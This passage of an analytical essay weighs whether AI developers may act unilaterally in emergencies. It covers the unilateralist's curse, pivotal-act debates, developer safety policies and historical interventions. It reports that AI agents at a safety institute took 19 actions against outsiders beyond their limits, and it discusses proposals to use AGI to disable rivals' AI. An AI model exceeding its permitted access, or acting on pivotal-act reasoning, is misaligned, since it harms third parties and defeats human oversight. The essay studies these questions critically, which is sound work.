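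The emergency would also share some of the conditions that AISI thinks contributed to the July incident: a very hard task, wide network access and incomplete instructions. But the developer's staff could watch the model throughout. Nobody was doing that in July, and the institute's security team noticed only on the 28th that its agents had begun acting against outsiders on the 25th.

The decision rule requires the chance of a backfire, which is different from the rate of unsanctioned actions. All 19 actions in July exceeded the agents' limits, but as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. A model could also follow its instructions exactly and still disable a ward if the instructions were wrong.

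A developer would have to rehearse the repair many times on a realistic copy of a hospital network to estimate the chance of a backfire directly. If the true chance were 10%, 29 rehearsals would all avoid disaster less than 5% of the time, so by a common statistical standard, 29 clean rehearsals support a claim that the chance is below 10%. About 75 are needed to support a claim that it is below 4%, the figure the engineers were supposed to reach while waiting for the ministry. The rehearsals could run at the same time, but if each took as long as a typical Zero Energy run, most would still be going when the ministry replied.

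The number of rehearsals needed grows quickly if each rehearsal covers one hospital and the operation covers many. Suppose the model will enter 100 hospitals, and a serious mistake in any of them could set off the backfire. If the mistakes are independent, keeping the overall chance to 10% requires a chance of about 0.1% per hospital, and showing that would take roughly 2,800 clean rehearsals. In practice, the mistakes would probably not be independent, because the same model would be installing the same patch everywhere. That makes a backfire somewhere less likely, but any backfire that does happen may hit every hospital at once.

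Nobody could do this work in 12 hours, but a developer could do much of it before any attack. The developer could build the copy with a hospital's engineers, test the model with the safeguard settings it would use in an emergency, and have people resist the model as a real technician might. The developer could also adopt the changes AISI made after July, which include live monitoring that can block an action and tight limits on what an agent can reach online. Those limits are harder to set for a rescue than for a test, because the model has to leave the developer's network. The developer would need the hospitals to supply a list of the machines the model may enter.

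## What if several developers each judge for themselves?

Suppose five companies each have a model that could attempt the hospital repair. Each has rehearsed it and honestly estimated how many lives deployment would save. If the repair would in fact cause deaths, four may work this out and hold back, but that doesn't protect the patients if the fifth gets it wrong and goes ahead.

When any one of several agents can do something that affects everyone, harmful acts happen too often, even if all the agents want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly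 remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Why the most hopeful estimate decides

In the paper's model, an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent estimates that value with a random error, which is independent of the other agents' errors and equally likely to make the estimate too high or too low. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

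As in the decision rule for a single developer, the value of a deployment is the number of lives it saves on average. Suppose the true value is −500 and the errors in the developers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 lives, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 500 lives of the truth.

1. A developer acts wrongly only if its error is greater than +500. The chance of this, p, is about 16%.
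2. The chance that it correctly holds back is 1 − p, or 84%.
3. The chance that all N developers hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ.
4. So the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A lone developer therefore goes ahead with this harmful deployment 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97%.

The highest of the five estimates determines the outcome, although the average would probably be close to the truth. The more developers there are, the further above the truth the highest estimate tends to be. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since none of the other bidders thought the item was worth that price.

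If the deployment is a good idea, having more developers helps. With a true value of +500, a lone developer would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, whereas at least one of five would almost certainly act.

The model assumes that companies care only about the common good, but real developers have conflicts of interest, which may make all of them too optimistic. If commercial bias added 250 lives to every estimate, the chance that at least one of the five went ahead with the harmful deployment would rise from 58% to 84%.

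The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts or how many do, but in a hospital it would matter a great deal. If two companies intervened on the same night, their AI systems might rewrite the same machine's software in incompatible ways, and each might mistake the other for part of the attack.

### Pooling, deferring and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They suggest several ways to do this.

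The obvious response is for the five companies to share their test results and reasoning. The hopeful company might then learn about a ventilator that its own rehearsals had left out. But a company may not know who else has a suitable model, and circulating details of an unrepaired flaw may be dangerous. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A developer that can't talk to the others can still raise its own bar for deploying. It can ask what the deployment is probably worth if every other developer has considered it and decided against it, much as a sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else has bid less. The paper calculates the best bar for a simple case, in which the true values of possible acts vary around zero about as widely as the agents' errors in estimating them. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate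 is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four the bar rises to one standard deviation.

With errors of 500 lives, that means a bar of 270 lives for two developers and 500 for four. The immediate hospital repair, which its developer estimates will save 700 lives on average, would clear both. If the errors were 1,000 lives, which is quite possible for an untried model, the bar for four developers would be 1,000 and the repair would not clear it.

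*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether the unilateralist's curse afflicts independent agents depends on how they reason. That is correct but of limited help. A developer that raises its bar for deployment can't make a competitor do the same, and it has to guess how many competitors there are, which is hard when companies keep their best models secret. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation this reasoning requires.

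Their remaining approach is deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer may still believe that the deployment would save lives, but it lets someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. Better rules would be to follow existing laws and institutions, to hold a vote, or, when there is no time for one, to act only if a majority would probably have voted in favour.

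Scientists have managed this kind of restraint without a law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. AI developers couldn't hold such a conference during an attack on hospitals, but they could agree beforehand on how they would decide.

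The table applies the model to five developers. The true value of the harmful deployment is one standard deviation below zero, and that of the beneficial one is one standard deviation above zero.

| Rule the five developers follow | Chance that a harmful deployment goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial deployment goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
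| Each acts only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero | 11% | 97% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates and act if the result is above zero | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can block the deployment | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging, and the companies would only have to say yes or no. It is much less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They also point out that some agents could have developed the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the act was a bad idea. A vote limited to those able to act would exclude these sceptics. For example, it would exclude a company that declined to build a model that can break into hospitals, though its opinion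 might be valuable.

A vote among developers can correct their errors about what the model will do, but it gives them no right to decide how much risk patients should bear. The ministry has a stronger claim to decide that. Deferring to the ministry also removes the unilateralist's curse among the companies that answer to it, but not among countries. If five developers in five countries each ask their own government, the most permissive government may decide for patients everywhere.

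### When the curse weakens

The 58% figure depends on the five errors being independent. Real developers train their models in similar ways and would probably rehearse the repair on similar copies of a hospital network, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each error came from a source common to all five, the chance that at least one acted wrongly would fall to about 41%. If the errors were identical, the chance would be 16%, the same as for a lone developer.

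Shared errors also make the remedies less useful. If all five companies have overlooked the same infusion pump, neither voting nor averaging their estimates will reveal the mistake. They would learn more from a hospital engineer who knows about the pump than from another AI company.

The curse is also milder when others can undo the act. But undoing it takes effort, and serious harm may come before anyone notices a problem. Agents who disagree may also keep reversing each other's work, which in a hospital could be worse than either making the repair or leaving it undone.

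If any one agent can block an act, the opposite problem arises, and beneficial acts are blocked too often. In a Norse myth that the paper retells, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he has to stay. As the last row of the table shows, a rule that lets any of five developers block a beneficial deployment stops it 58% of the time. Requiring approval from every country that the hospital repair might affect would have much the same result. Letting a hospital refuse the repair only on its own machines would do far less harm, unless the hostile program could use those machines to reinfect everyone else.

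History raises a further doubt. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a good deal of progress seems to have come from people who acted alone against the prevailing view. For example, Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, builds on this admission.

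The paper offers several answers. People may remember the successes better than the failures. If the imagined vote had also included the public, from whom the information was being kept secret, it might have favoured Ellsberg. If other pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone, the curse may happen to bring them closer to the right amount of independent action.

This last answer matters for AI developers because the pressures on them differ from case to case. A company thinking of entering hospitals' computers risks prison for its staff, so it will probably hold back unless its estimate is far above zero. Criminal law thus already raises the bar for acting, though rather crudely. A company that only wants to release a new defensive model faces much less legal danger, and competition pushes it to go first. If a legislature excused emergency intrusions, it would lower the bar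 for every developer, including the most optimistic one.

### Using AI to stop other people's AI

The curse is most serious when the emergency is someone else's AI. Many writers on AI safety worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. If a careless developer's AGI could kill everyone, a careful developer that builds AGI first might consider using it to stop the others.

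In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of AGI, makes roughly the argument that someone will have to do something of this kind. He calls it a pivotal act, a single action that durably removes the danger of catastrophe from other people's AI systems. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the essay at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

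1. Soon after one group can build AGI, other groups will be able to build it too.
2. Unless something stops them, at least one of these groups will build an unsafe AGI that destroys the world.
3. People can't stop them unaided, because the other groups are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped.
4. Any AI weak enough to be safe without special care is also too weak to stop them.
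5. So someone has to use a powerful AI, despite its dangers, to stop everyone else.

Yudkowsky's example of a sufficiently powerful act is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI. He later said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Critch was not sure whether Yudkowsky, in the essay, was advising developers to plan for such an act.

The curse supports the second step. Any one developer can release an AGI, so the developer that most underestimates the danger will tend to release first, and a world with many developers is in more danger than a world with one. But the same reasoning counts against the conclusion. If several developers are each prepared to carry out a pivotal act, the first to act will tend to be whichever trusts its own system most or the other developers' systems least.

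That developer would also have to be right that its own AGI will do what it is told, that the competitor's is as dangerous as it fears, and that nobody else can deal with the problem in time. If it is 80% sure of each, and the three are independent, it should be only about 51% sure of all three. The developer can't rehearse the act as it could rehearse a hospital repair, and probably couldn't undo it.

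### Critch's objections and the replies

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan needs staff who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other organisations will not want to work with it. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect each other, since a new recruit who disagrees with the plan might betray it. Once it has a powerful system, the company will be under pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

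Staff change jobs and talk, so competitors will learn that this company is willing to invade their property. They will then be more desperate to reach AGI first and will take more risks to do so, which could increase the danger from reckless developers that the plan was meant to reduce.

Critch also thinks the usual argument for acting alone is a fallacy. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI must therefore attack the rest. Long before then, the group will probably have developed abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch favours humanity having some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency,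 but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use those means.

One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are being pessimistic rather than committing a fallacy. According to the commenter, they usually imagine a world in which most institutions don't care about the danger. In such a world it is no use saying that the problem belongs to the United Nations, the commenter argued, because "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

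This reply seems logically sound. If outsiders will not act in time, the argument no longer has the gap that Critch found. The pessimists then have to defend the premise that outsiders will not act in time. The US directive of June 2026, which made Anthropic shut off two models within hours, is some evidence against them. But it applied to an American company under American law, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone could stop a project in a country that wanted it to continue.

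Another commenter questioned Critch and Yudkowsky's shared premise that other projects would probably lead to disaster if they continued. Instead of shutting down every project in advance, the group with the first safe AGI might help people withstand attacks, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses, or threaten to shut down only an AI that tried to harm many people. That would break fewer rules, but it works only if defence can keep up with attack, and nobody knows whether it can.

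### One act or many?

In a later essay, Critch accepts that humanity may need to make a drastic change of course, which he calls a pivotal outcome. He wants many institutions to bring it about together in a "pivotal process", though he doesn't claim that this will happen. For example, the internet could become far more secure and gain a network of devices that shut down machines running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed or installed part of it. Critch thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change bit by bit, and easier, because nobody would fear that one company was about to take over.

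Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than his own only because it is vaguer. He asked who would control the network, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. Someone else asked how often the network would raise false alarms, and what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

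These are good questions, and Critch's example doesn't resolve them. Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't make it voluntary for a country that never agreed. It does reduce the unilateralist's curse, because no single optimistic company can start the process and each participant has a chance to notice a mistake. But each participant can also stall the process, and one country that refuses to join could shelter the project everyone else fears.

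Defenders of pivotal acts add that "safer" can mean two things. A slow process may be less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but more likely to let someone else cause one while the participants negotiate. They are right to distinguish these risks, and a developer facing the hospital attack would have the same complaint about the ministry. But that developer can watch the program spread, whereas a developer that fears a competitor's next model has only a forecast, which would not meet the imminence requirement in some necessity defences.

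In his 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects that if AI progress is fairly gradual, a pivotal act would be risky or bloody. But without one, many groups would end up with AGI, and whoever attacked first would probably win. If that is right, even a peaceful developer would have a reason to strike early, for fear that somebody else would. The five companies in the hospital case don't have this problem, because none of them gains safety by acting before the others.

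In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky proposes a middle course for cautious developers, between striking first and standing aside. He compares developing powerful AI to a race in which anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine that kills everybody. Cautious developers have to go slowly enough to avoid the mines, but fast enough that careless ones don't get far ahead. He suggests that they work on making their systems safe, warn others of dangers they find, avoid racing each other, be careful about whom they share information with, and support monitoring that could catch dangerous projects. He also suggests using safe systems widely to make the world harder to attack.

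Most of this needs no intrusion into anyone's property. The defensive use he has in mind would include, for example, supplying a model to hospitals that want it. The weak point is that developers have to decide for themselves whether they count as cautious. Few companies would describe themselves as careless, so nearly all of them will think that a rule allowing cautious developers to proceed applies to them.

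### What companies have put in writing

Published safety policies show how developers expect to respond to each other. The versions below cover whether a company may relax its own safeguards because of what another developer is doing. In them, no company claims a right to shut down somebody else's AI.

In a footnote to its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said that in ordinary circumstances it would not count other companies' models when measuring how much risk its own model added. Otherwise, each company could excuse its own dangerous models by pointing to the others', and standards would fall everywhere.

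The exception was the emergency clause for an imminent global catastrophe, in which Anthropic promised to act only "in consultation with governmental authorities". That promise is weaker than it may look, because consulting a government means asking for its opinion, and the policy did not say what would happen if the government objected. The clause was also part of the procedure for changing the policy, which gave the final decision to Anthropic's board after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission.

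Anthropic dropped the clause from the second version of the policy, published in October 2024. A new footnote covered a more ordinary situation, in which another developer has reached, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. If that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its models would then add little to the total danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

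Under the 2023 provision, Anthropic would have relaxed its rules to help prevent a catastrophe, whereas under the 2024 provision it could relax them because someone else had already made the world dangerous. This second reason resembles the argument that adding to a risk makes little difference when others are already creating it, which the 2023 footnote had ruled out. The 2024 policy also dropped the promise to consult governments first.

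The version in force since July 2026 has no emergency clause either, but in it Anthropic explains its change of approach at more length. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. The policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

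Its firmest promises depend on what competitors do. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
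- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This list leaves out the most worrying situation, in which one competitor has an equally powerful model and poor safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies in that case, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. One company with poor safeguards can therefore release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors.

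The policy does make that course harder to take quietly. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a risk that others have already created, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These checks would catch some self-serving reasoning, but most of the people carrying them out are responsible for Anthropic's interests or mission, and none represents the public.

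Other leading developers have written similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

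Under all these clauses, a company must judge its competitors' safety from the outside, which makes the clauses vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each promise to keep strong safeguards unless a competitor has dropped its own. Each has an imperfect view of the other four, and the one with the lowest opinion of its competitors may relax its safeguards by mistake. The other four then have a real reason to relax theirs. OpenAI's condition would slow this decline, because a company that follows it has to stay safer than the competitor it is reacting to. But if that competitor has hardly any safeguards, the company can meet the condition with weak safeguards of its own.

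## How have private emergency actions turned out?

A written policy is a poor guide to how people behave in an emergency. In the best-known cases, most of which didn't involve AI, a private actor had a laboratory test, a repair program or a satellite network that might reduce a serious harm, and had to decide whether to use it without a public body's approval. We can compare the cases by what harm threatened, what permission the actor needed, whether it could reach the authority, what it did, and what followed.

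### Testing for the coronavirus in Seattle

In January 2020, doctors found the first confirmed US coronavirus patient near Seattle. The Seattle Flu Study, a research project funded by Bill Gates's private office, was already collecting nasal swabs there from people with coughs and fevers. Helen Chu of the University of Washington, one of the project's leaders, realised that its laboratory could test the swabs for the new virus. Nobody knew whether the virus was spreading locally, because the government's test kits were faulty and its rules restricted testing mainly to travellers and their contacts.

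Chu worked for a public university, but her team had no public mandate to look for the virus, and it faced three obstacles. Participants had agreed to flu research, not to coronavirus tests whose results might go to health officials. The laboratory had no certificate to report results to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised the test. The New York Times reported that state and federal officials repeatedly refused the team's requests for permission over several weeks.

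On 25 February the team began testing anyway, and it soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled. It told health officials, who sent the boy home from school, and a state laboratory confirmed the result. Officials then let the team test new samples under a new consent form, but within days state regulators told the team to stop until its own laboratory was certified.

The team acted after a refusal, which is usually the hardest kind of action to defend, yet few people now condemn it. The team already held the swabs, so it did not enter anyone's property. A false result could have frightened a family or wrongly reassured one, but it could not have killed thousands. The team reported its result at once, and the state could check it. The participants still had grounds for complaint, because the team had used their samples in a way they had not agreed to.

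The benefit is easy to exaggerate. On 29 February the FDA began letting certified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorisation, so a lawful route opened four days after the team broke the rules. Chu could not have known this would happen, and her uncertified laboratory would not have qualified. Her colleague Trevor Bedford inferred from the teenager's virus that the infection had probably been spreading unnoticed since the January patient. The team was right that the virus was spreading locally, but later genetic studies suggested that it had probably arrived separately from the January case.

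### Three ways to stop malicious software

The Welchia worm of August 2003 is the nearest precedent for the hospital repair. A week earlier, another worm, Blaster, had begun spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia entered a computer through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for more computers to infect. Its unknown author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

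Welchia's creator needed permission from each computer's owner but asked none of them. The worm flooded networks with traffic as it searched for new machines. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it interrupted the State Department's visa checks. Those organisations had to remove Welchia as well as the worm it was meant to remove. The disruption came mostly from the way Welchia spread, so testing its repair on one isolated computer would not have revealed the problem.

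Marcus Hutchins stopped a far more dangerous program without accessing anyone else's computer. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry was encrypting computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and hospitals turned patients away. Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address for about $11, as he often did to track infections. WannaCry was designed to stop if it could reach the address, so new infections did little further damage.

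Hutchins needed no permission, because anyone may register an unused address. But he didn't know what registering it would do. He later wrote that a colleague's mistaken report made him think for a while that he had triggered the encryption, which could have happened with a different program. Hutchins was lucky as well as skilful, and the case supports cheap, lawful action more than it supports trusting an expert's instinct. Registering the address also didn't repair the flaw or unlock any files, and he and his colleagues had to keep the address online while other people tried to knock it offline.

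Three months later the FBI arrested him over malware he had helped create years earlier. He pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to time served. An authority that decided in advance whom to trust in an emergency would probably have excluded him.

In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned servers and delete malware without telling the owners first. Early that year hackers had broken into organisations running Microsoft Exchange, an email server, and left small programs called web shells that let them return. Microsoft published patches on 2 March, but weeks later many owners had not removed the web shells. The FBI copied each shell as evidence and then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. It did not patch the servers or look for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

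The FBI deleted a file whose location it already knew and left everything else alone, while Welchia's author had tried to do much more. The FBI's operation therefore had less to go wrong, and no serious damage came to light. A private company could have deleted the same file just as carefully, so the court does not deserve all the credit. The judge did provide an outside check before the intrusion and a record of who was responsible for it. The operation also came more than five weeks after the patches, so it does not show that a court could have answered in 12 hours.

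### When companies set the terms

In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs almost every smartphone, announced a joint system that would use Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone with the coronavirus. They needed no licence to build it. Health authorities were easy to reach and wanted the help, but the companies set the conditions for using the system. Only public health bodies could use it, generally with one app per country. Their apps could not collect location data, and each phone had to check for matches itself instead of sending its record of encounters to a central database.

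Britain and France wanted their Covid-19 contact-tracing apps to use a central database, which would have told their epidemiologists more about how the virus spread. Apple would not relax the iPhone's limits on using Bluetooth in the background. In Britain's trial, the government's app detected about 4% of nearby iPhones, compared with 75% of Android phones. Britain dropped the app in June 2020 and launched one built on Apple and Google's system in September. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update that would have asked infected users to share the places they had checked in to, because it broke the companies' terms.

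Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2021 that the British app had prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 infections in England and Wales by the end of 2020, depending on the method. Many privacy researchers thought the companies had made the better choice, but the estimate doesn't show this, because nobody knows how well a central system with full access to the iPhone would have worked. Lazar distinguishes how much power someone has over each person from how many people they have power over, and Apple and Google had power over more people than most governments did. They also didn't have to give orders, because the phones made a central system unworkable.

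In Crimea, Elon Musk exercised power by refusing to provide a service. Ukraine's armed forces depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and they lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk initially said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage. After Musk objected, Isaacson corrected this to say that coverage had never been on there, and that Musk had declined an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it.

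Switching the service on and refusing to do so both risked serious harm. Musk feared that an attack on the fleet would lead Russia to escalate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that ships spared by the refusal went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Musk later said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have switched the service on if the president had told him to. If so, he could have asked the government to decide. It is unclear why a decision that might have led to nuclear war should have depended on whether a company's owner or a Ukrainian officer happened to ask Washington.

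Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones that October. This is some evidence against Musk's fear, but it can't settle whether the risk in September was worth taking. The case shows that a developer whose model could remedy an emergency can't avoid responsibility just by leaving it switched off. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave the US government at least some agreed terms to rely on.

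### Sharing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it shared only with selected defenders, on 7 April 2026. The company feared that other developers, and eventually criminals, would soon have models as good at finding software flaws, and it wanted defenders to find the flaws first. It had weeks or months to act rather than hours. No US law required permission. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, which gave them a chance to object but was not a request for approval.

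Anthropic chose the recipients, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. There is a good case for this choice, since one repair by Microsoft protects every hospital that installs it. But Amazon and Google were also major investors in Anthropic, and all the named launch partners were American. A foreign hospital depended on its suppliers being on the list and sending it the patches.

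The search found flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Later that month, Mozilla said that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had identified.

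Mythos also found a way to compromise HAWK, a candidate for a new security standard. According to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, this led the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to drop HAWK from consideration. In this case, a public body decided how to act on the model's finding before anyone came to depend on HAWK.

The complaints about access were aimed at the government as well as the company. When the June 2026 directive made Anthropic withdraw its newer models, dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter. Gold reported that they called it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without good reason, and asked for an open and scientific way of assessing risk. Their concerns were reasonable, but it would also be reasonable for an excluded hospital to ask Anthropic how it had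 drawn up its list.

It is hard to say how many attacks the early access prevented, because attackers never used most of the flaws found in the past and nobody can count break-ins that didn't happen. The programme did produce repairs, and because each maintainer chose whether to install them, it avoided the main moral problem of the hospital repair.

### The cryptography discoveries

In the autumn of 2026, the danger came from AI companies' own research. AI models had become good enough at mathematics to look for shortcuts to solving the problems that cryptography uses to protect bank payments, private messages and state secrets. These problems are meant to be too hard for an outsider to solve.

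On 30 November, Anthropic published one such result about ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST chose these two "post-quantum" standards to withstand quantum computers, which are still under development and could break much of today's encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack both standards. Three accompanying papers contained results that support the security of such systems.

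The attack is far from practical. A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. A computer had checked the proofs, but no independent human mathematician had, and only AI models had compared the computer-checked statements with the papers. The panel thought researchers would probably make the attack more efficient but was unsure whether it could ever become practical.

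Anthropic gave this result to the panel and the US government before publishing it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). This early access let outsiders correct exaggerated claims on the day the papers appeared. But rumours had already circulated for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, a method that secures much of the internet. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, quoted by Information Age, criticised Anthropic for letting the speculation build.

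The details of a second discovery are still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected cryptographic systems "currently in use". An American official told the Wall Street Journal that this was not the result Anthropic had published, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Journal's report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed it the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

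The companies told the American government first. Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Some large technology companies also heard something. In The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says his company "were briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. The public does not know which companies made the discovery or which systems it affects.

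*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished breakthroughs by the two companies. It also relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and to keep any further research within a small team working closely with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly already closed off its cryptography research from the rest of the company. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied the request.

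On the same day that the NSA called the danger "a significant threat", it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House said on 3 December that its officials and the AI companies had repeated the milder assessment at a meeting, CNA reported. Reuters could not reconcile the statements. Both could be true if, for example, an attack were very expensive or worked only against some systems, but outsiders cannot check. The companies that made the discoveries also helped to shape the milder assessment, which officials reached in consultation with technology companies, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

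The NSA's guidance doesn't reveal the answer either. In it, the NSA tells operators of military and classified networks to remove several common encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that none of these had government approval for such networks anyway. The guidance doesn't change the lattice-based standards, which are the ones in Anthropic's papers.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published flaw could help attackers long before banks and hospitals have replaced their systems. Spies are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade protects what they have taken. But a secret known to several companies can leak, and the laboratories may also be vulnerable to theft, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes.

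The NSA has a conflict of interest too. It protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so an undisclosed flaw can be useful to it. WannaCry spread with the help of an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had known about the flaw and kept it secret until someone obtained the tool. A developer that reports a dangerous discovery only to the NSA has told a public body that has a reason to leave the flaw unfixed. It would be better to also tell an agency that does no spying, and to agree on a date after which independent cryptographers may see the details.

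The response so far has been warnings and upgrades. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publicly backed the government's call to adopt post-quantum cryptography, and Cloudflare moved its own target date for the change forward to 2027. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the secret discovery. It is too early to say whether the secrecy protected people or only kept them from judging the danger.

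### What eight famous cases can support

The table sets out the answers to the five questions. The FBI was a public actor, so its case serves only as a comparison.

| Case | Harm threatened | Permission needed | Authority within reach? | What the actor did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
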